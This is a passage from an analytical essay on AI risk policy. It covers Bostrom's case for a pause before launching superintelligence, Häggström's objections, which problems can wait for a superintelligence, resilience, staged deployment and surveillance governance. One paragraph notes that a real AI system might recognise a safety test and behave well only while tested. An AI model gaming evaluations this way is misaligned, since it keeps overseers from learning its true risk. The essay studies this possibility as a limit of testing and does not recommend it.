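A year of delay may be more useful at some times than at others. Bostrom distinguishes the period before developers have a system capable of superintelligence from a possible pause between building it and using it widely. In the first period, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have the final system, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research.

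Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. Under many assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. It can even make sense to build the system sooner to reach the productive period earlier. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a possible benefit in starting an intelligence explosion sooner. It might be slower at its peak, because developers would have fewer untapped software improvements to exploit all at once. But both arguments depend on someone being able to slow down later. If competition makes a pause impossible, moving faster at the start only brings the launch forward.

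Bostrom warns that pauses can also go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which would cover little more than the first burst of progress.

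### Häggström's objections

Bostrom's paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised. He suspects that Bostrom could always disown a reckless conclusion by saying he had only calculated where one moral view leads.

Bostrom states the restriction and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But the omission is serious, as the table shows, and a reader in government might remember the advice and forget the restriction. Häggström fears this, and also worries that the argument will encourage the leaders of AI companies.

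He also thinks the paper misrepresents what living people want. Many care about what happens after their deaths, and he expects, without citing a survey, that most would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom partly allows for caution in a model where extra years gradually lose their value, but even there he counts only benefits to people alive now.

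The objection about consent is harder to answer. Häggström argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without agreement from a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never discusses consent. Bostrom's own results make the objection more pressing, because he finds that old, sick and poor people have reason to prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people do. No single date is best for everyone, and calculating how people's interests differ doesn't give anyone the authority to choose between them.

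### What can wait for a superintelligence

Some people think alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because nothing else will matter if a superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned one can solve everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this argument. There is little point in spending years searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. Problems that will arise only late in the intelligence explosion, such as controlling advanced nanotechnology, can mostly wait too.

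Other problems will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. New weapons might appear, or a small group might use less capable AI to seize control of a country. A superintelligence built later might then belong to that group, so asking it to restore the balance of power would not help.

Some opportunities will also disappear. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed that up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits, whichever of them builds superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one country has built it, that country will have much less reason to sign.

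Early work can also make AI help available sooner. Researchers can collect the data that an AI adviser would need, and governments can change rules that stop officials from using the best models. During very rapid change, getting good advice a few months earlier could make a large difference.

By this reasoning, work on an unidentified risk can wait for a superintelligence if the risk depends on some distant technology, but not if the danger is already present, and nobody can tell in advance which kind they are dealing with. It may be sensible to leave much of the search to a superintelligence, but it would be less sensible to wait for one before preparing a response, because laws, factories and stockpiles take years to prepare no matter who discovers the danger.

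### Protections that need no name for the danger

General resilience, such as food reserves, spare industrial capacity and the knowledge needed to rebuild, protects people from the effects of a disaster whatever its cause. Nuclear winter, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact would all ruin harvests, so food reserves would help with any of them, and with an unidentified danger that had the same effect. Resilience could also allow recovery from a collapse that would otherwise be permanent. But it is useless against anything that kills everyone at once, and weak against an enemy that could hunt for survivors, such as a hostile superintelligence.

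Broad monitoring works best on harms that build up slowly and leave measurable traces. Routine measurements revealed the ozone hole, and similar programmes could track new chemicals in the air and water, or unusual patterns of illness. They would give much less warning of a disease that takes decades to appear, like mesothelioma, and none of a danger like nuclear winter, which has no effects to measure until a nuclear war has started.

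Nielsen describes a more ambitious idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biosecurity company. People would wear devices that detected biological threats around them and adjusted their immune systems in real time. This might protect them from a pathogen nobody had predicted, but the idea is speculative. A device would have to recognise that something unfamiliar was harmful.

#### Deploying in stages

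A cautious society could introduce each new technology on a small scale and keep the ability to withdraw it. This works for harms that appear quickly and close to the source. After several De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in flight in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabins and windows. The accidents killed people, but few jets were in service at the time.

A small trial would not have exposed the danger of CFCs, because the damage came from the total amount the world released over many years. Being able to withdraw them quickly did help once scientists understood the problem. Neither small trials nor quick withdrawal would help much with mirror bacteria or dangerous ideas, because a single escape or publication might be impossible to reverse.

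Bostrom models how developers could apply the method to superintelligence too. In his model, the system's true risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch only once the results look good enough. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

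Such tests are better at exposing a terrible system than at measuring a moderately dangerous one. A system with a constant 10% risk would pass three tests 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time. In the model, a dangerous system fails as often as its risk implies, but a real one might recognise the test and behave well. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

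#### Building defences first

Bostrom (2019) recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the threat. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better detection of disease outbreaks.

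The policy requires some clue about which technologies are dangerous, so it offers no guidance on a danger that gives none. When Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, he has to give the balls different textures so that a person can guess a ball's colour before drawing it.

A defence against a known danger can still help against an unidentified one that works in the same way. A building with good air filters would protect people from an airborne virus that nobody has designed yet. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space secure enough for work on dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco. A rich country could therefore afford to protect many ordinary buildings if it had to. But filters would not stop an unknown danger that spread through crops, and Bostrom accepts that in some fields attackers may always have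 the advantage over defenders.

#### Making better decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse think better decision-making is especially promising because it would help with many problems at once, including ones nobody has foreseen. They suggest AI tools that check claims and make forecasts, and training for the officials who will have to use them. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a point at which governments should treat an intelligence explosion as under way, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, each step might seem too small to justify a response.

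These measures would help most with dangers that somebody has already noticed. Better institutions might have followed up Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos and given Szilard a fairer hearing, but they would not have given a committee in 1890 the physics that had not yet been discovered. They also need time to work, so they would do little about an accident that destroyed everything before anyone could respond.

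### What companies have reason to provide

Companies will pay for some of this protection voluntarily, especially where the harm is quick and obvious, as in aviation. When Nielsen asked a senior safety manager at a large airline what one change would make flying safer, the manager proposed turning the seats to face backwards, which passengers would hate. An industry left with only such small improvements has already dealt with most of the obvious dangers.

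Some AI safety work fits this pattern. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racist abuse from users and embarrassed the company. Nielsen thinks the episode helped persuade later developers to invest in methods for making models behave acceptably. Customers want models that follow instructions, so much alignment research also serves the companies' commercial interests.

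He expects markets to do much worse with the dangers that superintelligence uncovers. Many will stay hidden for a long time and come from the combined progress of a whole field, so no single company can be made to pay for the harm. For example, a company that designs new medicines with AI will take credit for them, but it is less likely to accept responsibility if someone else uses the same knowledge to design a poison.

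Nielsen argues that making AI obedient could even increase this danger, because useful and reliable systems spread faster and speed up discovery. He compares the effort to making matches safe, although societies control fire mainly by protecting everything around the match.

The comparison is convincing about misuse but less so about AI itself, since a match has no goals of its own. It is also less useful for unidentified risks, because people knew what fire did before they wrote fire codes. Neither a market nor a government can protect the world from a process that no one has described, so public money would have to go to the broader protections.

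### Policing and global governance

Bostrom argues that some discoveries would defeat all these protections. He thinks it plausible that if someone found an easy way to destroy a city with common materials, more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use it whatever the punishment. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because the remaining thousands could still do enough damage.

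If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, he says, civilisation needs much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let states stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance would make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons not to, for example when each could gain by attacking first. Some dangers would require both, since a single country that refused to watch its citizens could put everyone at risk.

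Bostrom's most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom points out that it would take years to build, while instructions for a new weapon could spread in days. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency.

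This would help with deliberate misuse of a newly discovered danger, because police could begin looking for it almost immediately. It would do little about an unidentified danger. If nobody knows that an experiment could end in catastrophe, an officer watching it will have no reason to stop it. Global governance has a similar limit, since it could have enforced a worldwide ban on CFCs only after somebody had discovered the harm.

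These powers could also cause a lasting catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that they could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, no rival country would remain as an example of a better way of living. A permanent global tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Leaving the system switched off would not remove this danger, because a future government could switch it on.

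If the system prevented half of the unforeseen catastrophes in Ord's estimate, it would lower the risk over a century by about 1.7 percentage points. On this measure, it would do more harm than good if its chance of leading to a permanent tyranny were higher than about 1.7%, even without counting the loss of privacy. It is hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that for a system that watches every person on Earth. The system would also prevent some known dangers, which would raise the acceptable chance of tyranny, but it would probably prevent fewer than half of the unforeseen ones.

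Bostrom claims that the possibility of a very destructive invention is another reason for these powers, but he does not say whether their benefits outweigh their dangers.

Nielsen agrees that monitoring has been essential to safety in aviation, nuclear power and many other fields, but he doesn't want safety to depend on governments being trustworthy. He hopes technology can limit what those doing the monitoring learn. For example, a DNA manufacturer might screen orders while they remain encrypted, and inspectors might verify a nuclear warhead without seeing its design. Nobody yet knows how to extend this to a whole society. These methods would reduce the danger of abuse, but they wouldn't help find unforeseen risks, because a screening program can stop only the kinds of DNA it has been programmed to detect.
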